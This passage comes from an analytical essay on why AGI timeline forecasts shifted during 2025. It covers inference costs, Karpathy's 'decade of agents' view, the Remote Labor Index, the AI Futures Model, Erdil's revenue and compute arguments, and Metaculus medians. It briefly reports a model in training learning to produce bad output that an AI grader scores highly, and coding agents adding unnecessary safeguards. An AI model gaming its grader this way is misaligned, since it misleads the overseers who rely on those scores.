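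Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to both the cost argument and the scaling argument. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, accepted that new abilities often arrive with a high cost per use but said the cost then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Although GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated that costs fall overall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although this may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

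At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. This is a good answer for forecasts of when AI will be cheap enough to replace workers. It matters less for forecasts such as Greenblatt's, which depend on when the first system can do the work, because a leading company might pay a great deal to run that system.

The reply about scaling is more relevant to those forecasts. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its o1 chart, and Ord had to estimate the slope from only a few points. Epoch AI pointed to much smaller experiments in which one training method improved more than twice as steeply as another. If OpenAI could double its slope in the same way, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to consider a slowdown more likely, but the exact multipliers are too uncertain to predict when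 one would happen.

### Karpathy's decade

Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy had called this the decade of agents, in response to claims that 2025 would be the year of agents. He meant agents that could work something like an employee or intern. He used Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them impressive, but thought they weren't intelligent enough for such a job, lacked the necessary skill with computers and images, and couldn't learn continually.

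When Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or 50, Karpathy said he was relying on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me". His experience gives this estimate some weight, but he presented it as an intuition.

He doubted that AI research would be automated rapidly because of his recent experience with coding agents. They had been of little help when he wrote nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot. They kept suggesting a standard tool for coordinating several processors, although he had deliberately written his own. They also added unnecessary safeguards and used outdated commands. They did better on routine code and on rewriting a component in Rust. He knew that programming language less well,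 but he had a working version of the component and tests to check the result.

Karpathy concluded that the models were poor at writing code nobody had written before. Patel suggested that this mattered for forecasts like *AI 2027*, since new AI research consists largely of such code. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer. One programmer's month with the tools of autumn 2025 is limited evidence, but it is consistent with METR's developer trial, where AI helped least on the projects people knew best.

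He also shared Ord's concern about reinforcement learning, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw". Training reinforces every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the mistakes. Grading each step separately would help, but companies would need another language model to do it, and the model in training soon learns to produce bad output that the grader scores highly. Karpathy thought the field needed perhaps three to five more advances in its training algorithms.

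Fortune (2025) made Karpathy's estimate sound more pessimistic than it was by reporting that he thought AGI was "at least a decade away", when he had said about a decade. Willison (2025), who had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents, noticed that he and Karpathy were using different definitions of "agent". The interview is evidence that a well-informed person had a long timeline, and people who heard it may have changed theirs, but it doesn't show that Karpathy had changed his own forecast during the year.

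### The Remote Labor Index

Later that month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole paid projects, including product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio editing, games and data analysis. Most came from people who had already done the work for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

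The agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the finished work. Three people then compared the result with the professional's version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had found that a design could meet every requirement in a detailed marking scheme and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

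The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These percentages correspond to about six, four and two projects, which is too few to rank the agents reliably, but all of them clearly failed almost every project. The evaluators judged 46% of the deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and almost 18% had corrupted files. In one typical failure, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent produced eight seconds. The successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

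This result was striking for anyone who defined AGI as a system that can do most remote jobs, but it was less relevant to the automation of coding. The index excludes back-end software development, which its evaluation platform couldn't easily display, and contains a lot of visual work. It also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or joining a team, which would probably be harder for an agent.

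A score near zero can also hide progress, because an agent gets no credit for a project that is nearly acceptable. When evaluators compared agents directly with each other, newer models generally did better. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1%. Some of the increase may have come from a better setup, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it.

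The newer results also raised a problem for forecasts based on time horizons. Across the index, models were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Models could finish some long coding or art projects in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A month-long horizon on software tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how much other work AI can do.

### Patel's December essay

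Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* brought together the arguments about learning. AI companies were paying for large numbers of training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with very short timelines, because a system that could learn on the job like a person wouldn't need advance training on each piece of software.

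Some people in the industry hoped to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve continual learning. Patel found it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem human researchers had worked on for decades. He also rejected the idea that businesses were just slow to adopt AI, arguing that an AI truly equivalent to a human worker would be easier to bring in than a new employee. He expected companies to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

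His argument is strongest against forecasts of AGI within two or three years. It's weaker against the possibility that narrow skills are enough to speed up AI research, since the companies had the most training tasks and the clearest results in programming.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

The model releases of late 2025 gave more reason for optimism. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November, scored about 31% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles that o3 had solved. GPT-5 had scored about 10%, so this was a large improvement on problems meant to be new to the model. However, the Center for AI Safety later reported that Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, so it was no better at freelance work than the October agents.

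Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, less than four months after GPT-5. METR first measured its 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's. But METR had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The true horizon could have been no longer than GPT-5's, or well beyond the eight hours that Greenblatt had once thought plausible for the summer.

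*AI 2027* updated its forecast to later dates at the end of December, despite both releases. The new forecast depended mainly on a different way of modelling AI research, so a better result from a single AI model could only have changed it slightly.

### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Project replaced both of its April timelines models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It works roughly as follows:

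1. The model starts with METR's time-horizon trend. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need.
2. It relates the trend to "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, instead of simply extending it over time. Progress can therefore slow if chips, investment, energy or researchers become harder to add.
3. Each further doubling of the horizon can become easier or harder. As in April, the AI Futures Project favours doublings that become easier.
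4. AI tools speed up coding, which improves software efficiency and brings the next generation of AI sooner. This has limits, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and writing the code faster doesn't give them more of it.
5. After the automated coder arrives, the model follows "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it can fully automate AI R&D.
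6. The AI systems then improve themselves. Depending on the settings, they reach superintelligence within months or slow down and need much more computing power. The project's AGI milestone, TED-AI, falls somewhere along this path.

As before, the forecasters run many simulations and then adjust the result for things the model leaves out.

To qualify as an automated coder, a system must be as productive by itself as the project's human coders would be without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. A system qualifies as TED-AI if a large technology company could use it to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. The project considers its translation from AI research skills to such general abilities very rough.

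### Why the dates moved by three to five years

With median settings, the April models predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The new model predicted one in 2032. The AI Futures Project says the new model's date for full coding automation is about three to five years later, mainly because it has smaller speed-ups in AI research before that point.

As an invented example, suppose human researchers alone would need nine years to fully automate coding. AI tools that made their work three times as fast on average would cut that to three years, while tools that made it only 1.5 times as fast would cut it to six. In the real model, growth in computing power also contributes, so the effect of the speedup is less direct.

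titotal had criticised this part of the April models in June, when he showed that their assumed speed-ups didn't fit the recent past. There was still no reliable measurement of the true speed-up. Some Anthropic researchers said AI had more than doubled their productivity, but METR's trial had shown how badly people can misjudge this.

The project says modelling changes moved its forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The shift of three to five years was therefore mostly a correction of an earlier mistake rather than a sign of disappointment with the AI systems of 2025. The criticism and METR's trial may have helped the forecasters find the mistake.

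The new model still relies on judgement. Its developers call many of the settings intuitive guesses and say nobody should trust it completely. It also still depends on METR's software tasks, which may not represent other work well.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's new medians

The AI Futures Project has published a record of both men's median dates for AGI, in the TED-AI sense.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
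|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo gave his August date after a conversation with Greenblatt, and he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's revision. They disagreed about how likely horizon doublings were to speed up sharply before models could do month-long tasks. Greenblatt thought there was a 10% to 15% chance that this would halve the average doubling time he expected, while Kokotajlo thought the chance was about 35%. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap than Kokotajlo did between success on month-long benchmark tasks and the automation of real research engineering.

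In November Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. When the new forecasting model came out, its dates were later than his intuition suggested. He still felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He gave little weight to most supposed limits of current methods, though two seemed plausible to him, continual learning and the amount of data that AI models need.

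With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because training data might become a bottleneck. He had made a similar adjustment in April and thought events had justified it. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

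The rest of the wait is the time from automated coding to AGI. The April work assumed that, once AI fully automated research, each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. Five doublings would then take 7.4 times as long as the first, compared with 2.8 times under the old assumption. More computing power shortens this time, and doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

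Lifland thought the model was too slow here because it left out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. His own median for AGI was January 2035, about a year and a half before the model's and two and a half years after his date for the automated coder.

### How newspapers reported the change

Several newspapers covered the new model as if the authors had abandoned a firm prediction for 2027. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that its authors had never been confident about 2027. They had only considered it more likely than any other single year.

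In a hypothetical forecast, AGI has a 17% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is near the end of 2028. Someone who reports the most likely year in one update and the median in the next will show a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the old most likely year with the date from the new model at median settings, and that the Post also compared the old year with Kokotajlo's new medians. His January median of December 2030 is about three and a half years after mid-2027. If his April median of 2028 means the middle of that year, his median moved by about two and a half years between April and January.

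The newspapers also attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the default display used Lifland's settings. The website labelled the settings as Lifland's, but readers could easily miss the label. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't made its old medians or its new most likely year very prominent. After the articles appeared, it changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

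## Epoch AI's researchers during 2025

Forecasters relied heavily on Epoch AI's data in 2025, but the organisation doesn't seem to have published its own date for AGI that year. It released measurements, models and reports, while its staff gave personal opinions in a newsletter and on a podcast, and those opinions differed by decades. Epoch AI also found that benchmark scores had been rising faster since 2024, although many forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025.

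### What individual staff expected

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who disagreed the most, compared their timelines in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast episode released on 28 March 2025. Barnett said he usually gave some of the earliest dates in Epoch AI's internal forecasting exercises, and he thought Erdil's were the latest. In September, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, discussed the years up to 2040 on the same podcast. The table also includes Erdil's estimates from *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, and from his April 2025 newsletter article.

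| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median wait | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years | 2063 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI can do any job a person could do remotely | About 30 years | 2055 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | About 35 years | 2060 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years | 2045 |
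| Barnett | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Economic growth above 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
| Sevilla and Edelman | September 2025 | Economic growth of 10% a year | Not given as a median | 2035 |

Modern economies grow by about 2% a year, so all the growth milestones would be dramatic. They also depend on more than what AI can do. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% even if cheap AI matched humans at everything. Using 75%, a 50% chance of such growth requires a 67% chance of having the AI. His median for the AI itself was therefore earlier than his median for the growth, at 10 to 15 years or perhaps less.

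Erdil's estimate for nearly the same milestone fell from 30 years to 20 within a month. He doesn't explain the difference in his April article. He may have changed his mind, or his estimates may be imprecise enough to vary by that much.

Tamay Besiroglu, another Epoch AI researcher, appeared with Erdil on Patel's podcast, in an episode that Wiblin lists as *AGI is still 30 years away*. The number matches Erdil's March estimate, so the title isn't good evidence of what Besiroglu thought. All three men left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Founders of such a company usually have a reason to promise early results, so Erdil's long timeline is hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

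### Why Erdil gave little weight to reasoning models

Erdil had shortened his timeline since 2023, mainly because AI companies were earning more than he had expected. He had thought it might take them ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but by March 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029. AI's progress in mathematics had also surprised him, but he considered it far less relevant because little of the economy consists of doing mathematics.

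Erdil also thought the abilities that most jobs need would be harder to automate. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do well at what people find difficult and badly at what people find easy. He gave the example of chess, where computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation to play like a world champion as to play like a decent club player. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so he concluded that evolution had never optimised people for chess. Nearly everyone can handle objects or adapt a plan when circumstances change, which suggests that evolution did optimise these abilities and that they will be harder for AI to match.

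In about five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to competing with the best in contests. They had improved much more slowly at carrying out plans. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although its training data included many guides to the game. Barnett, whose timeline was much shorter, saw the same problem in OpenAI's Operator, which kept getting stuck in loops on simple web pages.

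### Extrapolating revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and that revenue is a better guide. He estimated how much revenue full automation would bring:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
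2. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
3. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he reduced the total to $20 trillion.

He then extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips. If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annualised revenue had grown by a fairly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion.

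Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. Internet companies had slowed in a similar way. Their revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice more between 2000 and 2025.

He wrote that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade timeline. That seems wrong. The table below assumes that revenue needs seven more doublings and that the first takes a year.

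| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (a constant yearly amount) | 127 |

A mild slowdown would still allow full automation of remote work in the mid-2030s, so Erdil's date depends heavily on how quickly growth slows. He gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. AI companies' revenue growth showed no sign of slowing in 2025. By Epoch AI's later count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold.

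### Whether AI could speed up its own development

Revenue could also grow faster than the trend if AI systems automated AI research. In a software-only singularity, better AI software does more and better research, which improves the software further without needing many more chips. *AI 2027* depends on something like this.

Erdil had three objections. Researchers' work is messy, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Progress also needs experiments and data, and extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of either. Finally, many important software improvements only work in very large training runs, so software progress might slow if computing power grew more slowly.

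He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He still gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Lifland, replied to this kind of objection in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. They imagined an AI company with the same total computing power as a real one but fewer researchers and less time. They argued that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of very fast automated researchers to make much more.

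The example shows that researchers' time matters, but adding researchers may have less effect than losing them. A company that loses most of its researchers can't make good use of its chips, while one with a million researchers still can't run more experiments than its chips allow, although it could choose and design those experiments better.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that researchers can probably substitute for computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. It concluded that there was a good chance a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow a software intelligence explosion until late in the process.

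Another reply is that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and neither research effort nor computing power became the only thing that mattered. But most of that growth went into larger experiments, so the history supports this reply much less if progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run near the largest scale.

The AI Futures Project's December model accounted for the limits on experiments, which brought it somewhat closer to Erdil's position, but the dispute was still open in 2026. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July report arguing that, even with millions of automated researchers, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity.

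### How much computing power the work would need

Erdil also expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about 1,000 times in translation and less than ten times in the research tasks done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Agents also produce a lot of reasoning for each action. He therefore thought AI would initially need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

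He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate and companies spent $10 trillion a year on them, total capacity in 20 years would be about 10^26 operations per second, roughly ten times that of all human brains combined.

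This calculation seems to put the date too late, because remote workers are only part of the world's population and AI would match their combined brainpower well before it exceeded everyone's tenfold. The estimate for the brain is also very rough. Erdil's stronger evidence was that AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard NVIDIA chip, or its equivalent. That revenue was close to economic output per person worldwide and hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously.

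### What the GATE model calculates

A week before the podcast with Barnett, Epoch AI had released an economic model that can produce explosive growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI development and the economy affect each other. It works as a loop:

1. The simulated economy invests part of its output in AI.
2. The investment buys computing power for training and running AI systems.
3. More computing power lets AI automate more of the tasks that people do.
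4. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest.

*GATE*'s main assumption is that enough computing power will produce AI that can do more and more human work. The paper combines this with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from new ideas that become harder to find, so research effort has to keep increasing. It also includes adjustment costs, which make sudden increases in investment expensive.

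In some simulations, the economy reinvests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI. This result depends on the chosen settings, which users can change in an online version. Epoch AI said the model still needed calibration with real-world data before it could produce realistic predictions. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but thought it a valuable starting point for debate.

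Erdil was the paper's first author, so publishing a simulation of explosive growth didn't commit him to an early date. The model also fits his argument well, since he expected rapid growth to come from broad automation and reinvestment.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In September, Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It came closer to an organisational forecast but still gave no date for AGI. If current trends continued, the computing clusters for training the largest models would cost more than $100 billion by 2030 and need gigawatts of power. A single training run could use 10^29 operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4's.

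Epoch AI considered several reasons why this growth might stop and found none compelling. Public human-written text would last until at least 2027, and companies could add synthetic data. Electricity was unlikely to become a bottleneck before 2028. Investors might lose interest, but revenue would justify the spending if it kept growing at its recent rate.

Sevilla and Edelman were slightly more cautious about computing power. Training computation had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because training runs were getting longer. On the podcast, one of them expected growth of about 2.5 to 3 times a year once runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^29 five years later requires growth of 2.9 times a year, so the projection barely fits the slower rate.

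Epoch AI expected modest benefits compared with the investment. It forecast that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description, help mathematicians formalise proofs and answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures. It expected these abilities to eventually make researchers 10% to 20% more productive at the tasks where they use AI. It based this figure on software engineering, where six of seven studies had found gains of 20% to 70% and one had found a slowdown. It expected few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from AI, because trials take so long.

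Todd had used similar trends in computing power to argue for AGI by 2030. The difference is in how much work a given increase in computation will automate, which Epoch AI's trends in chips and electricity can't show.

Sevilla and Edelman were bolder in conversation. Both expected fairly competent agents by 2030. One wouldn't have been surprised if people had stopped writing code by then, though the other initially would have been. They came fairly close to agreeing that AI could write most code while engineers decided what to build, tested it and talked to other teams.

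### How Epoch AI measured the acceleration

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that progress on its Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up by about 90% in April 2024. The index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150.

The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept only the 17 that had set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, testing 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, and scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

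Seventeen data points don't determine the size or date of the speed-up very precisely. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% intervals ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

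Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models, but even o1-preview came out in September 2024, after the interval had ended. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits two lines that must meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the lines could only fit that jump by changing slope before it happened.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each data set and tested how well they predicted later scores. Across the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, the predictions were best when reasoning models had a separate line. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

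A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies hadn't focused on in their recent training. However, the comparison relied on only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that did show acceleration largely test programming and mathematics. They leave out most of what Erdil thought would determine AI's economic value, such as adapting a plan or learning how a workplace operates.

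The timing also helps reconcile the finding with the later AGI dates. Epoch AI's record score rose by about 16 points during 2024, from GPT-4's 125.8 to o1's 142.3. During 2025 it rose by about 12, to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the smaller rise isn't good evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't suggest another acceleration either. Forecasters who had already reacted to o1 and o3 had little reason to move their dates earlier again just because progress continued at the new rate.

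### The same benchmarks and different dates

Erdil and Lifland disagreed more about what benchmark scores meant for AGI than about how quickly the scores would rise. Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-authors accepted that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they still considered tests such as RE-Bench important evidence of how close AI research was to automation. Erdil doubted that strong results on such tests meant a system could do a researcher's whole job.

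Suppose, with invented numbers, that both men expect AI to complete month-long benchmark tasks in 2029 and agree that the remaining abilities would take another 16 years at the 2025 rate of progress. If AI makes research eight times as fast, close to Lifland's April estimate for a superhuman coder, those 16 years shrink to two and AGI arrives in 2031. If a shortage of experiments and data prevents any speed-up, it arrives in 2045.

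These dates match Lifland's and Erdil's medians in April 2025, although the two milestones differ. Erdil's requires AI to have taken over remote work, while Lifland's requires only a system capable of expert work. Higher benchmark scores in 2026 would be consistent with both forecasts. A large measured speed-up in AI research or a sharp rise in revenue per chip would count against Erdil's forecast.

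## Which evidence moved the forecasts

Some of the movement toward later dates in 2025 can be explained without any evidence about AI. A forecaster who gives some probability to AGI arriving in a given year has to move that probability to later years if the year ends without AGI, which makes the median later too. Only the remaining movement could be due to reasoning models, time horizons or agents.

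### How far waiting alone moves a median

On 4 February 2025, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the forecast on the strong Metaculus question were about 1.9, 5.4 and 14.1 years away. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fits these numbers closely. The calculation below is only an illustration, because the real forecast was not exactly lognormal.

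1. The median sets the centre of the curve at μ = ln 5.4 = 1.69. The quartiles set its spread at σ = ln(14.1/1.9) / (2 × 0.674) = 1.49.
2. By 29 January 2026, 0.98 years had passed. The curve gives that period a probability of Φ((ln 0.98 − 1.69) / 1.49), or about 13%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. AGI hadn't arrived, so the 13% has to go, and the other 87% becomes the whole distribution. Its midpoint is where the old curve reaches 13% plus half of 87%, or about 56%.
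4. The old curve reaches 56% after 6.8 years, in December 2031. The median has moved 1.4 years later with no other news.

The observed median moved 40 months, from mid-2030 to November 2033. The passage of time without AGI would alone account for 17 of those months. It would also lengthen the remaining wait slightly, from 5.4 years to 5.8, so a longer wait doesn't by itself show that anyone has become more pessimistic.

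The result is sensitive to the 13%, which seems high for a system that has to assemble a model car. If members really gave the first year only 5%, the same calculation moves the median by about half a year. The effect also appears only when members revise their forecasts, and many leave old ones in place.

The Metaculus median was August 2033 in a copy of the question from 20 September 2025. This reading falls between August and October, so it helps to date the rest of the move. The table's third column shows the fitted curve applied to each period.

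| Period | Observed move (months) | Waiting alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February to 9 August 2025 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 9 August to 20 September 2025 | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 20 September 2025 to 29 January 2026 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Whole period | 40 | 17 | 23 |

Almost all of the move had happened by late September. Ord's case against further scaling, the Karpathy interview and the Remote Labor Index came out in October, and Patel's essay in December, so they can't have caused it. Over the last four months the median moved less than the passage of time alone would imply. Perhaps the strong models released in November made some members more optimistic, or few members revised their forecasts.

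The result depends heavily on the starting date. From 22 December 2024, before the winter dip, the same method gives 17 of the observed 22 months. On that comparison, the members' views of AI barely changed over the whole period, and most of what needs explaining is the dip and the recovery.

### Reasoning models and their limits

The early shortening of timelines fits well with the arrival of reasoning models. The strong median moved about 18 months earlier in the six weeks after OpenAI announced o3. The passage of time without AGI can't explain that shift, because it only pushes forecasts later. Company leaders also made confident statements in those weeks, which may have contributed, but their confidence probably rested partly on the same models.

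The limits of these models are also consistent with the reversal. People gradually found that skill at checkable problems didn't carry over to much ordinary work, and that longer reasoning was expensive. But because they learned this gradually, there is no specific date around which to look for a change in forecasts, and Metaculus has no reading for the strong question between late February and August.

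The sharpest dated change followed the release of GPT-5. The Metaculus copy from 9 August, two days after the release, shows a median of July 2032, and six weeks later the median was 13 months further out. About two years of the overall move had already happened by 9 August, before GPT-5 could have had much effect. GPT-5 is the obvious explanation for the 13-month change, although the number of forecasters also rose from 1,741 to about 1,800, and the newcomers may have moved the median too.

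### Time horizons at or above the trend

The reversal is harder to explain with METR's measurements. Time horizons grew faster in 2025 than over the long term, which on its own was a reason to forecast somewhat earlier dates. Only someone who had expected even faster growth, as Greenblatt had, could take it as a reason for later ones. Kokotajlo said METR's first graph had slightly relieved him and moved him towards later dates, though most of his change from 2027 to 2028 had other causes.

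By December, Kokotajlo thought the faster growth came from a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning. He thought companies couldn't continue that scale-up, as Ord had also argued, so he leaned towards expecting growth to return to its slower long-term average. This explanation gave him no reason to expect AGI sooner.

How he extrapolated the trend mattered more than the newest data point. With his other settings fixed, the AI Futures Project model predicted an automated coder in 2034 if horizons grew exponentially at their long-term rate, and in 2030 if they kept doubling about every four months, as they had recently. The horizon data gave forecasters a common starting point, but two people could accept every measurement and still differ by four years.

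### Agents and workplaces

Disappointing agents fit the summer changes better. In mid-July, three and a half months after the AI 2027 scenario was published, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) compared the scenario with actual events. About 13% of the time between its publication and June 2027, when the scenario has a fully self-improving AI, had passed. METR's developer trial had appeared a few days earlier. METR (2025) lists a Reuters report of 10 July with a headline about AI slowing down experienced developers, so forecasters very likely knew about the trial.

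However, the two Metaculus questions don't clearly support this explanation. The weak question's median moved slightly earlier between 18 July and the end of August, which is reasonable because its criteria include nothing like a job. But the strong question doesn't test workplace performance either, and its median moved much later. If agents were the reason, many members must have been forecasting AGI as they understood it, without paying much attention to the written criteria.

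METR's repeat of the trial later weakened this evidence. In 2026 the AI Futures Project treated the repeat's smallest estimate, a 1.04x speed-up, as roughly a lower bound, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up from AI coding tools was 2x. Updating a forecast based on the original trial's slowdown could still have been reasonable in July, when it was the best measurement available.

### Corrections to the forecasters' own models

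Some forecasters changed their forecasts because they found mistakes in their work. The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its new model is the most precise published account of any forecast change in 2025. With Lifland's median settings, one version of the April model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December model predicted one in December 2031. The project breaks down this nearly five-year difference roughly as follows.

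| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI tools speed up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The largest change came mainly from correcting a logical error. The April model assumed that AI tools which made researchers twice as productive would double the rate of software progress forever, when in fact each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. The model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before full automation. Half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the rest came from a choice that the forecasters later considered too optimistic.

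Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from METR's results being slower than expected. The April settings had assumed unusually fast growth in the time horizon at 80% reliability, so progress fell short of them even though it was above trend. The comparison also left out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50% reliability. New evidence about AI's abilities accounts for roughly an eighth of the delay, although the projections for chips and staff may have reflected other news.

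### What the forecasters gave as their reasons

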